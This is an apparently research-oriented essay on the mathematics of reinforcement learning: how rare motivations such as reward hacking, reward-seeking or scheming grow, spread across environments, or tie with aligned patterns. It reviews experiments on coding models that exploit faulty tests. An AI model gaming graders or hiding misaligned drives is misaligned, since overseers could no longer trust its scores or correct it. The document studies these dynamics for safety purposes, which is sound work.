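The natural policy gradient gives the same equation. The odds grow exponentially, by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$ per unit, however rare the motivation is. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.2$, the log-odds take 6.9/0.2, or about 35 units, to climb from −6.9 to zero.

The ordinary softmax gradient multiplies each logit's push by the option's own share. The better motivation earns $(1-p)\Delta$ more than the average, so its logit rises at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$. Its rival earns $p\Delta$ less than the average and has a share of $1-p$, so its logit falls at the same rate. Together these give

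$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

At a share of 0.001, the log-odds grow about 500 times more slowly than under replicator dynamics. Integrating from the starting share to parity gives the whole wait:

$$T = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1-p}{p} - \frac{p}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right].$$

For a rare motivation the first term in the brackets is by far the largest, so $T$ is roughly $1/(2\Delta p)$.

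| Starting share | Reward gap | Units to parity, natural policy gradient | Units to parity, ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 23 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 35 | 2,530 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 460 | 5,410 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 691 | 50,600 |

Making the motivation ten times rarer lengthens the wait by about half under the natural policy gradient and multiplies it by more than nine under the ordinary policy gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would amount to 1,040 units, which is long enough for every case in the natural gradient column but only one in the ordinary gradient column.

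The slow cases are also easy to misjudge while they are happening. In the second row, the share takes half of the 2,530 units to reach 0.002 and nearly nine-tenths of them to reach 0.01. Someone who checked the model halfway through would see almost no change and might reasonably conclude that the pressure was too weak to matter.

Real algorithms don't match either column exactly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the equation for GRPO, which divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma$. They found that the share of the better option grows in proportion to

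$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The start is therefore still slow, but dividing by $\sigma$ speeds it up. If the usual behaviour passes 80% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.4, so a gap of 0.2 acts like a gap of 0.5 and the 2,530 units shrink to roughly 1,000.

In a theoretical model of training with unreliable graders, correct solutions win out if they are more likely to pass than incorrect ones, and lose out if they are less likely to. The size of the gap affects only how fast this happens. The researchers who built the model tested it by training a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python while randomly corrupting its grades. Accuracy rose when correct solutions were still more likely to pass than incorrect ones, and fell when they were less likely to. This is decent evidence that weak but consistent pressure accumulates in a real network. But it tells us little about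 a motivation that starts with a share of 0.001, because correct and incorrect answers are both common at the start of such a run.

### How the hack overtakes faithful work

The coding model with three options, which fails for a reward of 0, works faithfully for 0.8 or hacks for 1, takes much longer than the table suggests. It starts with shares of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that the hack must win eventually, but the proof gives no date. Solving the exact softmax equations for these starting shares gives one:

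| Units of time | State of training | Share of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failing has a share of 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 8 | Faithful work draws level with failing | 0.0017 |
| 17 | Faithful work reaches 0.90 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | Failures are rare | 0.00009 |
| 74,000 | The hack is at its rarest | 0.00002 |
| 279,000 | The hack is spreading | 0.0004 |
| 286,000 | The hack draws level with faithful work | 0.50 |

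At a learning rate of 0.1, the model learns faithful work in fewer than 200 updates and needs another 2.9 million updates to switch to the hack. Under the natural policy gradient, the hack would catch up with faithful work after only 23 units.

The remaining failures cause the delay. Even rare failures pull the average reward slightly below 0.8, so faithful work still scores above average. Because the model almost always works faithfully, that behaviour gets nearly the full benefit of its small advantage, while the hack's larger advantage has almost no effect because the model hardly ever hacks. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. They give a condition for escaping the trap, which in this example requires the hack to be at least twice as common as failing. Until then, the hack keeps becoming rarer relative to faithful work, even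 though it earns more reward.

When the hack starts out much rarer than faithful work and failing is common, the wait is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{(r_2 - r_3)\,p_2\,p_3}{6\,\Delta^2\,p_1^2},$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the starting shares of the hack, faithful work and failing, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards for faithful work and failing, and $\Delta$ is the hack's advantage over faithful work. Halving either the hack's starting share or its advantage now makes the wait four times as long, instead of twice as long. A small gap and a rare motivation are each a much bigger obstacle when the model also has a worse option to unlearn.

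Mei and Osband plot a similar case in which three options have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting shares of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The ordinary gradient took more than 7,000 updates to escape from the second-best option. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had compared this start with one in which the first two shares were swapped, and the model converged quickly from the swapped start.

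The 2020 paper also proves a general result that after $t$ updates at a learning rate of 0.4, the model's average reward is within $1/(c^2 t)$ of the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest share that the best option ever has. In the example with the hack, $c$ is about 0.00002, so the theorem guarantees a reward within 0.01 of the best only after some 260 billion updates. The worst case is even worse for tasks with many steps. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems where the number of updates grows extremely fast as the agent has to look further ahead, even from a reasonable start and with no sampling noise.

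Long plateaus also appear when a neural network replaces the separate logits. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) argue that these plateaus arise because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data. An agent that is good at one thing mostly gathers experience of that thing, so it can end up learning skills one at a time even though learning them together would be faster.

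Developers would like to shorten such plateaus, because a rare strategy may be a good one. Mei and Osband study an update that gives more weight to actions that are surprising and better than average, and less to those that are surprising and worse. It removes most of the influence of rare failures, so training leaves the plateau much sooner. They also construct a case where the update gets stuck because different situations share parameters, but in a test on handwritten digits, a network with shared parameters recovered faster with this update than with the ordinary gradient. An update like this would speed up the learning of both a brilliant solution and a hack that the grader rewards equally.

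### One run is not the average run

These waits are calculated from the average update, but a real run depends on which episodes it happens to sample. In the faithful-or-hack model, each update compares every sampled response's reward with the average of the others in its batch. If a batch of eight contains seven failures and one hack, the hack's logit rises by 0.125 per unit of learning rate, compared with 0.0009 for the average first update. That single batch raises the logit as much as about 136 average first updates would, and it makes another hack in the next batch slightly more likely. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with small batches and large steps therefore scattered from an identical start, some ending near faithful work and others near the hack.

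The scatter depends on when the run stops. Geodesic suggests starting the simulation with faithful work favoured, watching the model learn it, and then raising the number of updates. The paths that had been heading for faithful work then turn sharply toward the hack. This agrees with the exact solution, in which the hack's share rises from 0.0004 to parity in the last 7,000 of 286,000 units. In this model, a start that favours faithful work delays the hack by an amount that varies from run to run. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way.

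*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) now provides some evidence from language models. The researchers recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small Qwen3 models solved LeetCode problems and could cheat in one of two ways. They measured onset as the first update at which at least half of the responses were hacks, which is close to the time to parity. Some models that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach onset than models that had hacked less. The order of the problems, the number of responses per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected when onset occurred. When the researchers used five runs of a recipe to predict the typical onset in five more, they were off by about 24% on average.

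Hacking could take over in these runs even though they averaged only about 230 updates. The exact softmax solution, with its hundreds of thousands of units, therefore predicts this kind of hack poorly. Either the hacks started out more common than one in a thousand, or strengthening a hack on one problem strengthened it on others, or the real updates were larger. Deng and colleagues' simulator allows hacking to spread between problems.

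Sampling can also prevent a takeover permanently. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) show that the natural policy gradient loses its advantage when it has to learn from sampled actions. Suppose a model works faithfully 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise hacks, and it learns from one response at a time without subtracting an average reward. At a learning rate of 0.1, each faithful response raises the faithful option's logit by about 0.08, which makes a hack less likely next time. Even over an endless run, the chance of the model ever hacking is only about 1.3%. If it did hack, the hack's logit would rise by 100 and hacking would take over at once.

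The figure of 35 units averages these two outcomes, and almost no individual run comes close to it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) also proves that a model with two options can choose the worse one forever, and finds that large steps make this more likely. In the 2021 analysis, the ordinary softmax gradient doesn't have this problem, and it reaches the best option with a probability that approaches one. The same paper proves that any method that uses only its own samples and converges faster in the long run than the ordinary gradient must sometimes fail. Most training recipes for language models subtract an average reward and limit the size of each change, so they are much less prone to such extreme jumps.

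A rare enough motivation may never appear during training, in which case its reward advantage has no effect. In a run of 500 updates with 512 episodes each, a motivation that drives one in a million episodes on average has a 77% chance of driving none.

### What interrupts the build-up

With two motivations, both formulas depend only on the accumulated gap, which is the reward gap multiplied by the learning rate and summed over all updates. For the better-rewarded motivation to grow from a share of 0.001 to 0.5, the accumulated gap must reach 6.9 under the natural policy gradient and about 506 under the ordinary policy gradient. Anything that shrinks this sum can leave the better-rewarded motivation rare at the end of training.

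Lowering the learning rate during a run directly reduces how much weak pressure adds up. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 in favor of one motivation accumulates to 10 over 10,000 updates, which is enough for that motivation to reach parity under the natural policy gradient. If developers instead lower the learning rate steadily from 0.1 to zero, the total is 5 and the motivation finishes with a share of about 0.13. Under the ordinary gradient, its share would barely move in either case.

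The reward gap can also shrink as the model improves. The hack earns 0.2 more than faithful work because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and reinforcement learning should raise that figure. Suppose the gap halves at regular intervals. The hack then reaches parity under the natural policy gradient only if each halving takes at least 24 units, and under the ordinary gradient only if it takes at least 1,755. Fast improvement can therefore keep the hack from reaching parity, but only on tasks that honest work can solve, because a faulty test keeps rewarding a wrong answer however skilled the model is.

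On other tasks, hacking may earn less reward than not hacking, perhaps because a stricter grader catches it. If a hack gains 0.2 on 60% of tasks and loses 0.25 on the rest, its average advantage is 0.02, and the wait under the natural policy gradient grows from 35 units to 345. This assumes the model has a single tendency to hack across all tasks, but a model that can tell the graders apart may learn to hack only where hacking raises its reward. EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking* and found it surprisingly hard to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models don't carry a tendency to hack from one problem to the next, in which case training would have to build up hacking from a tiny share on each problem separately.

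If the gap reverses partway through a run, the earlier training slows the learner's adjustment. Hennes and colleagues had a softmax learner play a guessing game against an opponent that always chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner was slow to switch to tails because by then it almost never chose tails. When they added a third move that always lost, the learner's losses compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. The useless move had the same effect as the rare failures in the hacking example. A loophole that opens late in training might therefore go unused for a long time if the model has already learned to avoid anything like it.

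Even so, good initial values often don't last when the reward for cheating is large. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) put an open model with 20 billion parameters through several stages of character training meant to instil good values, then trained it on coding tasks it could hack. The character training did not prevent the hacking. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a subtler drift, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning for capabilities.

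Nathan Hu drew a similar lesson in a comment after further training reduced reward hacking in Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. He took the result as support for the conjecture that long-run incentives matter more than initial conditions, especially in less capable models, but he also mentioned evidence that capable models' values can "crystallize" and resist change. The conjecture seems right for behaviour that is common enough to sample and visibly changes the score. None of these experiments tests a motivation that starts at a frequency of one in a thousand and earns 0.01 more reward.

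### Which quantities anyone can measure

To predict a takeover, researchers need the starting share, the reward gap, the number of updates and the effect of each update on the log-odds. They can estimate the starting share of a visible hack by sampling the model before training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found exploits in 4% of one coding model's solutions before any further training and 41% after supervised and reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning alone raised the rate from 3% to 17%. Very small shares are harder to estimate, since 3,000 responses without a hack are still consistent with a share of about 0.1%.

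More samples of ordinary work don't help identify a model's motivations, because a model that wants to do the task and a schemer write the same fix when the tests are sound. Some experiments change a model's beliefs about the grader, but nobody has used them to reliably estimate how common reward-seeking is before training begins.

The reward gap has the same limitation. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) grades the same code with one evaluator that can be fooled and another that can't, which shows how much reward comes from the hacks. Measuring the gap between two motivations would also require knowing how an AI with each motivation behaves on every kind of task in training, including whether a schemer's extra reasoning lowers its reward.

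The number of updates is the easiest to find, at least for published runs. The same study reports 500. But a published learning rate applies to the network's weights, and there is no standard way to convert it into a change in a motivation's log-odds. The before-and-after rates don't provide that conversion either. If Qwen3-8B's rise from 3% to 17% had happened in the two-option model, it would have taken an accumulated gap of about 1.9 under the natural policy gradient and about 16 under the ordinary one. Measurements taken throughout a run could help distinguish the two rules, because with a constant gap and learning rate, the log-odds should rise in a straight line under the natural policy gradient and accelerate under the ordinary one.

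Deng and colleagues avoid the conversion by fitting their simulator to the recorded course of training. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted the typical onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion to within about 11%, which was more accurate than an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Their method relies on a detector that can label each response as correct, a hack or something else, and no such detector exists for the motivation behind a correct response.

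## How pressure combines across many training environments

The waits calculated so far apply to a single task, or to a hack that acts as one tendency wherever it appears. Developers train on many environments at once, each a kind of task with its own grader, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists the extension to many tasks as an open problem. This extension could change the result a lot. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes were spread evenly over 10,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them would have at most 530 episodes in which to grow. Thinking about what the grader rewards might help in every environment. Even if it drove only one episode in 1,000, it would get 5,300 episodes of practice, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest.

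*Physics of RL* (2026), a post by a co-author of a paper on training models not to scheme, builds a small mathematical model of this idea. Its hypothesis is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the post, a reward-seeker is any AI that habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. This includes schemers that reason this way.

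### Two ways of scoring well

The model in *Physics of RL* sorts episodes into two kinds. In a share $p$ of them, the AI reasons about reward and earns $s$ on average. In the rest it relies on habits suited to that environment, which the post calls the local skill, and earns $\ell$. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell.$$

Each of these three quantities stays between 0 and 1 because it is a sigmoid of an underlying number, such as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises or lowers the underlying numbers by gradient ascent on $J$. If $z$, $u$ and $v$ are the numbers behind $p$, $s$ and $\ell$, differentiating gives

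$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a_z\,p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The first equation matches the growth formula for two motivations, apart from a factor of two. The difference $s-\ell$, which the post calls the skill gap, is the reward gap between the two kinds of episode. This gap can now change during training, because each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it. The constants $a_z$, $a_s$ and $a_\ell$ are learnabilities, which set how much each quantity changes for a given push from training.

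While reward-focused reasoning is rare, its share grows slowly and the local skill gets nearly all the practice. The local skill may therefore close the gap before reward-focused reasoning becomes common.

One case has an exact solution. Suppose that reasoning about reward earns a fixed $s$ from the start and never improves. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time. Reward-focused reasoning then reaches half of all episodes before the local skill catches up only if

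$$\frac{1}{p_0} - 2 + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \;\le\; \frac{a_z}{a_\ell}\int_{\ell_0}^{s}\frac{s-\ell}{\ell^2(1-\ell)^2}\,d\ell,$$

where $p_0$ and $\ell_0$ are the starting values. With $s = 0.8$ and $\ell_0 = 0.5$, the integral is about 0.83. With a starting share of 0.001, the left side is about 1,005, so $a_z$ would have to be about 1,200 times $a_\ell$. If the two learnabilities both equal 1, the local skill catches up after 6.5 units of time, and in that time the share grows only from 0.001 to 0.0010008. An initial advantage of 0.3 has achieved almost nothing.

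*Physics of RL* also considers a case where the reward-focused skill can improve, which makes it easier for that skill to win, and where both skills can eventually become perfect. Reward-focused reasoning can then win in a single environment through a skill gap, if the local skill doesn't learn too fast, or through a learnability gap, where it starts with no advantage but improves quickly enough to gain one. When reward-focused reasoning is rare, the second route requires a much larger learnability. For example, if both skills start equal and the AI reasons about reward in one episode out of 100, the reward-focused skill pulls ahead only if its learnability is more than 99 times that of the local skill.

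The learnability of fitness-seeking could be high. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* defines a fitness-seeker as an AI motivated by performing well in training and evaluations. The essay predicts that such an AI would adapt to a new reward from very little data, because it mostly just has to update its beliefs about what earns reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that thinking about reward might lead an AI to try effective strategies even if it was bad at first, but that drives specific to one environment might make the best strategies there easier to find. Both points depend on how easily the AI can work out what the grader rewards, which is easy when it can see the tests and much harder when a reward model scores the tone of an answer.

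### More environments

With several environments, learning in one can affect behaviour in another. *Physics of RL* calls this transfer, and gives each of the three quantities its own amount. In the simplest case, $N$ environments are identical and each passes on a fraction $c$ of every change to each of the others. A learnability of $a$ then acts like

$$a\,\big[1 + (N-1)\,c\big].$$

The equations are otherwise the same as for a single environment. More environments help reward-focused reasoning if it transfers better than the local skills, because training in every environment then increases its share, while each local skill improves mostly through training in its own environment.

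The post defines critical diversity as the number of environments at which reward-focused reasoning wins. It assumes that this reasoning starts with a skill advantage and transfers well between environments, while local skills barely transfer. Its main result is that critical diversity is higher when reward-focused reasoning is rarer at the start of training, and that the relationship is roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

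The exact solution above shows where such a line comes from. The next table keeps the same numbers, with a fixed reward-focused skill of 0.8 and a local skill that starts at 0.5. It assumes that half of every change in the share transfers and that local skills don't transfer. The last column shows the results if training follows the natural policy gradient instead, with transfer adding up in the same way.

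| Starting share of reward-focused reasoning | Critical diversity, ordinary gradient | Critical diversity, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 246 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,400 | 71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 24,000 | 95 |

Under the ordinary gradient, the push on a rare pattern is proportional to its share, and transfer adds up the pushes from all the environments. A pattern that is ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many environments. The natural policy gradient doesn't slow down rare patterns, so the same tenfold drop adds only about 24 environments. Rarer patterns need more environments under both algorithms, but the relationship is linear only under the ordinary gradient. Using that linear relationship to predict how much diversity is safe would require knowing which algorithm a real training run resembles.

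The result also depends on the assumption that local skills hardly transfer. As $N$ grows, the advantage that diversity gives to reward-focused reasoning approaches a ceiling, which is the transfer of its share divided by the transfer of the local skill. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.01, the ceiling is 50. With these values, in the table's example under the ordinary gradient, reasoning that starts at one in ten needs 31 environments instead of 24. Reasoning that starts at one in 100 needs an advantage of 123, so no number of environments is enough for it to win.

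*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another. Each has a position in an abstract space, and what the AI learns in one environment transfers more to nearby ones. The starting skills, starting shares and learnabilities vary at random. The simulations use up to 10,000 environments in three arrangements, one of which has 100 dimensions. If reward-focused reasoning helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills, it again becomes more common as diversity increases, and the critical diversity depends on the starting share in much the same way as before.

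In these simulations, the result depends less on the environments being identical, but the simulations still assume the transfer that produces it. The post also rescales the distances in each arrangement so that the critical diversities match at one reference point. The absolute numbers of environments are therefore uninformative, though the slopes are still informative.

### Does transfer add up?

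It is a strong assumption that transfer from many environments adds up, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give it some independent support in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their theory, a model first picks a reasoning strategy for a prompt and then carries it out. Fixed numerical features describe each prompt, and two prompts overlap to the extent that they share features. Cheng and colleagues prove that the change in a strategy's log-odds on a new prompt is the sum of its changes on the training prompts, each weighted by the overlap. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by 10 on each of four prompts, and the new prompt has an overlap of 0.25 with each, the odds on the new prompt also rise tenfold.

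In the same theory, a strategy that works on many training prompts can beat more specialised ones. After unlimited training with a vanishingly small KL penalty, only the strategies with the most support survive on a new prompt. A strategy's support is the new prompt's total overlap with the training prompts where that strategy works. If there are ten training prompts, each with an overlap of 0.1, a strategy that works on all ten has a support of 1. A strategy that works on only one has a support of 0.1 and disappears, even if it was much more common at the start.

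But the proof assumes that the training prompts share no features. On those prompts, the general strategy therefore gains no advantage over a local one that also works, and the two keep their original proportions. The argument in *Physics of RL* requires transfer between training environments, which this theorem leaves out. Cheng and colleagues do note that their analysis extends to some prompts that share features. A real network also changes its features as it learns.

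Training on one kind of task doesn't always improve performance on others. In one set of experiments, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion were trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data made it better at coding, but not at every task. A larger collection of environments may therefore include some that push a model in opposing directions, in which case adding environments would not steadily increase the total pressure.

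In one case from the experiments, training on mathematics alone also strengthened a useful general method in coding, and that method has nothing to do with graders. After the training, Qwen used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to look through, in 11 of 16 answers to a coding question. The original model used it in none of its 16 answers.

### Other general skills

A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably transfers well across environments but isn't reward-seeking. This is a serious problem for the model's conclusion, though not for its mathematics. The model counts everything other than reward-focused reasoning as local skill, and assumes local skill transfers badly. But the habit of working out what the user meant and doing it is also useful in nearly every environment. If this habit transfers as well as reasoning about reward does, the ratio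 of the two transfers is 1, and adding environments gives neither an advantage.

So the model gives good reason to expect diverse training to favour general patterns over narrow ones, but much less reason to expect any particular general pattern to win. The post partly acknowledges this, noting that the same analysis could apply to other patterns that help across much of training, such as seeking power as a means to an end. To beat a general habit of doing the task, reasoning about reward would still need to score better, be learned faster or be more common at the start. It would score better where tests are faulty, for example.

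The commenter who brought up arithmetic also wants the model to account for the resources that learning takes. Learning a separate skill for every environment takes a lot of them, and a single general skill that did equally well could take fewer. This would strengthen the case for reward-focused reasoning. But if that reasoning is added to the local skills instead of replacing them, the AI still has to learn those skills, and reasoning about reward takes additional resources.

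This objection bears on another assumption in the post, that getting better at a task by habit doesn't improve the AI's performance when it reasons about reward. The post says this is probably quite unrealistic and suggests letting local practice improve the reward-focused skill, but not the reverse. It predicts that reward-seeking would then emerge more easily, because the local skill would have a harder time catching up.

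In the coding example, once the AI can do the task, reasoning about the grader adds only 0.01 reward per episode on average, all of it from the faulty test. If the extra reasoning also reduces reward by more than 0.01 per episode, perhaps through a penalty on long answers, the AI earns less overall. *Physics of RL* explicitly leaves such penalties aside. A capable AI might also learn to reason about the grader only when a test looks wrong, which would avoid most of the loss.

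That possibility doesn't fit easily into a model with two kinds of episode. An AI may consider both what the user wants and what the tests check in the same chain of thought, and it may think about graders in coding tasks but hardly ever in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something to measure on a particular set of tasks. A single share for each environment can represent some of this variation, but not a mixture of motives within one episode.

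### How to test the model

The post proposes testing its assumptions on small language models that researchers have deliberately set up for the purpose. It considers existing training runs hopelessly difficult to use, because nobody could examine the assumptions one at a time. The proposed experiments would go in this order:

1. Create environments where reasoning about reward helps, either by fine-tuning the model or by adjusting the tasks until there is a skill gap.
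2. Train the model on examples of such reasoning, so that it is common enough for a small reinforcement learning run to find.
3. Run reinforcement learning on each environment separately, and check whether a larger skill gap makes the reasoning take over sooner. Then measure how much the reasoning and the skills transfer to environments that were not part of the run.
4. Train on larger and larger sets of environments, and check whether the reasoning can start out rarer and still win.

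The last experiment is the most direct test of the hypothesis about diversity. It would be more informative with a comparison group of models that have an equally common habit of reasoning about the user's intentions. If both habits spread in the same way, the benefit would come from generality rather than from seeking reward.

The post also asks whether the curves in single environments look roughly sigmoidal, but this is a weak test. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to their models' scores over the first 200 training steps, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power. The two were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the rising curve did better for the model trained only on mathematics, while the one that levels off did better for the model trained on mathematics and code. Many different mechanisms could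 produce either shape, so measuring transfer directly would be more useful.

Existing evidence about transfer is tentative and mixed. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't carry hacking from one problem to the next, which would mean that transfer is low. Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more responsive to a grader's supposed preferences about coding style, which suggests that more than a narrow trick transferred. Neither project varied the number of training environments while holding the total number of episodes fixed. A test of critical diversity in a short run would need to do this, because otherwise a model trained on more environments would also have had more training.

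## What decides when two motivations earn the same reward

Reasoning about the grader and working out what the user meant could both spread across many environments. On coding tasks with sound tests, they lead to the same fix and the same grade, so selecting more strongly for reward doesn't favor either one. The balance between them can still shift during training. Which one gains depends on how common each was at the start, on chance, and on what the network learns most easily.

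### The likelier option gains

Suppose that options $i$ and $j$ both earn the highest available reward, $r^*$, and at least one other option earns less. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the logit of option $i$ rises at the rate $\pi_i(r^*-J)$ and that of option $j$ at the rate $\pi_j(r^*-J)$. The logarithm of the ratio of their shares is the difference between their logits, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (\pi_i-\pi_j)(r^*-J).$$

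Softmax never reduces an option's probability to zero, so the worse option always keeps some probability and the average reward $J$ stays below $r^*$. If option $i$ starts out more likely, both factors on the right are positive and the ratio grows. It can't fall back to one, because it rises whenever it is above one. So the option that starts out more likely keeps gaining probability relative to the other, even though both earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* appears to contain the first proof of this result, and Geodesic later published the shorter argument given here.

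The more likely option gains on the other only because the ordinary gradient scales each option's update by its share. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each share grows at the same rate, $r^*-J$, so the ratio of the shares stays fixed. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the effect comes from the learning rule.

As an invented example, let a coding model fail 90% of the time, for a reward of 0. It succeeds as a task-doer 6% of the time and as a schemer 4% of the time, for a reward of 1 either way. Solving the exact softmax equations gives:

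| Units of time | Failing | Task-doer | Schemer | Task-doer's share divided by schemer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 1.5 |
| 17 | 0.10 | 0.735 | 0.165 | 4.4 |
| 69 | 0.01 | 0.915 | 0.075 | 12 |
| 540 | 0.001 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 36 |

If the task-doer starts at 6% and the schemer at 4%, the ratio stays at 1.5 under replicator dynamics, and the model ends up as a task-doer 60% of the time and a schemer 40% of the time. If the starting percentages were reversed, the two columns would swap.

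*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* leaves open how the best options divide the total probability in the end. For exact softmax updates, two quantities that stay constant during training determine the split. One is the sum of all the logits, because their changes add up to zero. The other is $e^{-z_j}-e^{-z_i}$, where $i$ is the likelier of two good options and $j$ is the other, because both terms fall at the same rate when the rewards are equal. As the logit for failing falls without limit, the sum of the two good options' logits must rise without limit. But $e^{-z_j}$ can't drop below the constant difference, so $z_j$ stays finite and only $z_i$ rises without limit. With unlimited training, the probability of the likelier option therefore approaches 1, however small its initial lead was.

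Much of the shift happens while the model is still learning the task, because once failures are rare, $r^*-J$ is close to zero and the ratio changes slowly. A motivation that becomes common only after the model has mastered the task would gain little from this effect.

Chance can also break a tie. Suppose two motivations each pass 80% of the tasks, start with equal shares and are the only ones competing. Training favours neither on average, but a lucky batch still favours one. In the softmax model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 8 episodes, the odds between them typically change by a factor of about 4 in either direction over 10,000 updates. With batches of 512, the factor is about 1.2. Geodesic's simulations show a similar scatter when two equally rewarded options start exactly equal and a third earns less.

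In a toy setting, GRPO also favours the most likely of several equally rewarded options. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a softmax policy over a set of outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. Almost all of the probability ended up on the correct output that was most likely at the start. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a related loss of variety in language models, in which reinforcement learning makes a model settle on a few solutions to a problem and neglect other valid ones. This lowers the model's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. The paper supports the idea that a real network can concentrate on some of several equally good answers. It is weaker evidence about motivations, which may share most of their parameters and can produce identical answers.

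### Policies that agree only in training

Geodesic applied the same mathematics to what it calls cognitive patterns, meaning the drives behind an action. In its simulation, an aligned pattern and a misaligned one complete the training task equally often but behave differently elsewhere. Three runs started with different mixtures of the two patterns and had indistinguishable success rates during training. Only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern than the misaligned one behaved well outside training.

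*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* tested something similar on real networks. In its experiment with Alice and Bob, the characters earned different rewards, so training could favor one over the other. In another of its experiments, two policies earned the same reward. The researchers labelled questions with a year from 2024 to 2027 and taught Gemma 3 1B a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. About 80% of the examples came from the policy with the 2024 cutoff, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer. Those two policies differ only on questions labelled 2026, which the run left out.

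The 2025 policy started out three times as common as the 2026 policy and rose to 81%. If their ratio had stayed fixed while the 2024 policy disappeared, the 2025 policy would have reached 75%. The exact softmax equations give about 96% by the time the 2024 policy's share has fallen to 1%. The observed 81% lies between these two figures, but it isn't enough to identify the learning rule, because the 2024 policy may have kept part of the remaining 19%.

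A second round of training, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 policy to 96%. The tie had left this policy rare, but training could still select it once it earned more reward. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because none of the three policies answers them.

The researchers also built a mixture of twenty policies. Each question carried one of six labels, A to F, and each policy answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. After training on A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answered all three. Its accuracy was roughly 60% on those labels and zero on B, C and E, although the underlying questions were of the same kind.

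Larger models and less artificial cues gave similar results. When the researchers repeated the Alice and Bob experiment with Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell from 44% to zero on the other label. In another version, a model either reasoned in English, answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or reasoned in Chinese and did the reverse. The reward depended only on the final answers to B questions, but those answers came with Chinese reasoning. Training raised the rate of Chinese reasoning on A questions too, from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

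None of the mixtures in these experiments included a policy that answered every question. In the six-label experiment, such a policy would have earned exactly as much as the one that won, and its starting share could have decided which of the two won. The fall to zero therefore depends partly on which policies the researchers supplied. They describe the set-up as deliberately simple, and found it hard to make the models, tasks and cues more realistic all at once. They also needed several attempts to get the mixture of English and Chinese reasoning to work. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve performance on one set of tasks and ruin it on another just by selecting between policies, but they don't show how often this happens in natural training.

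### Compliance that depends on being watched

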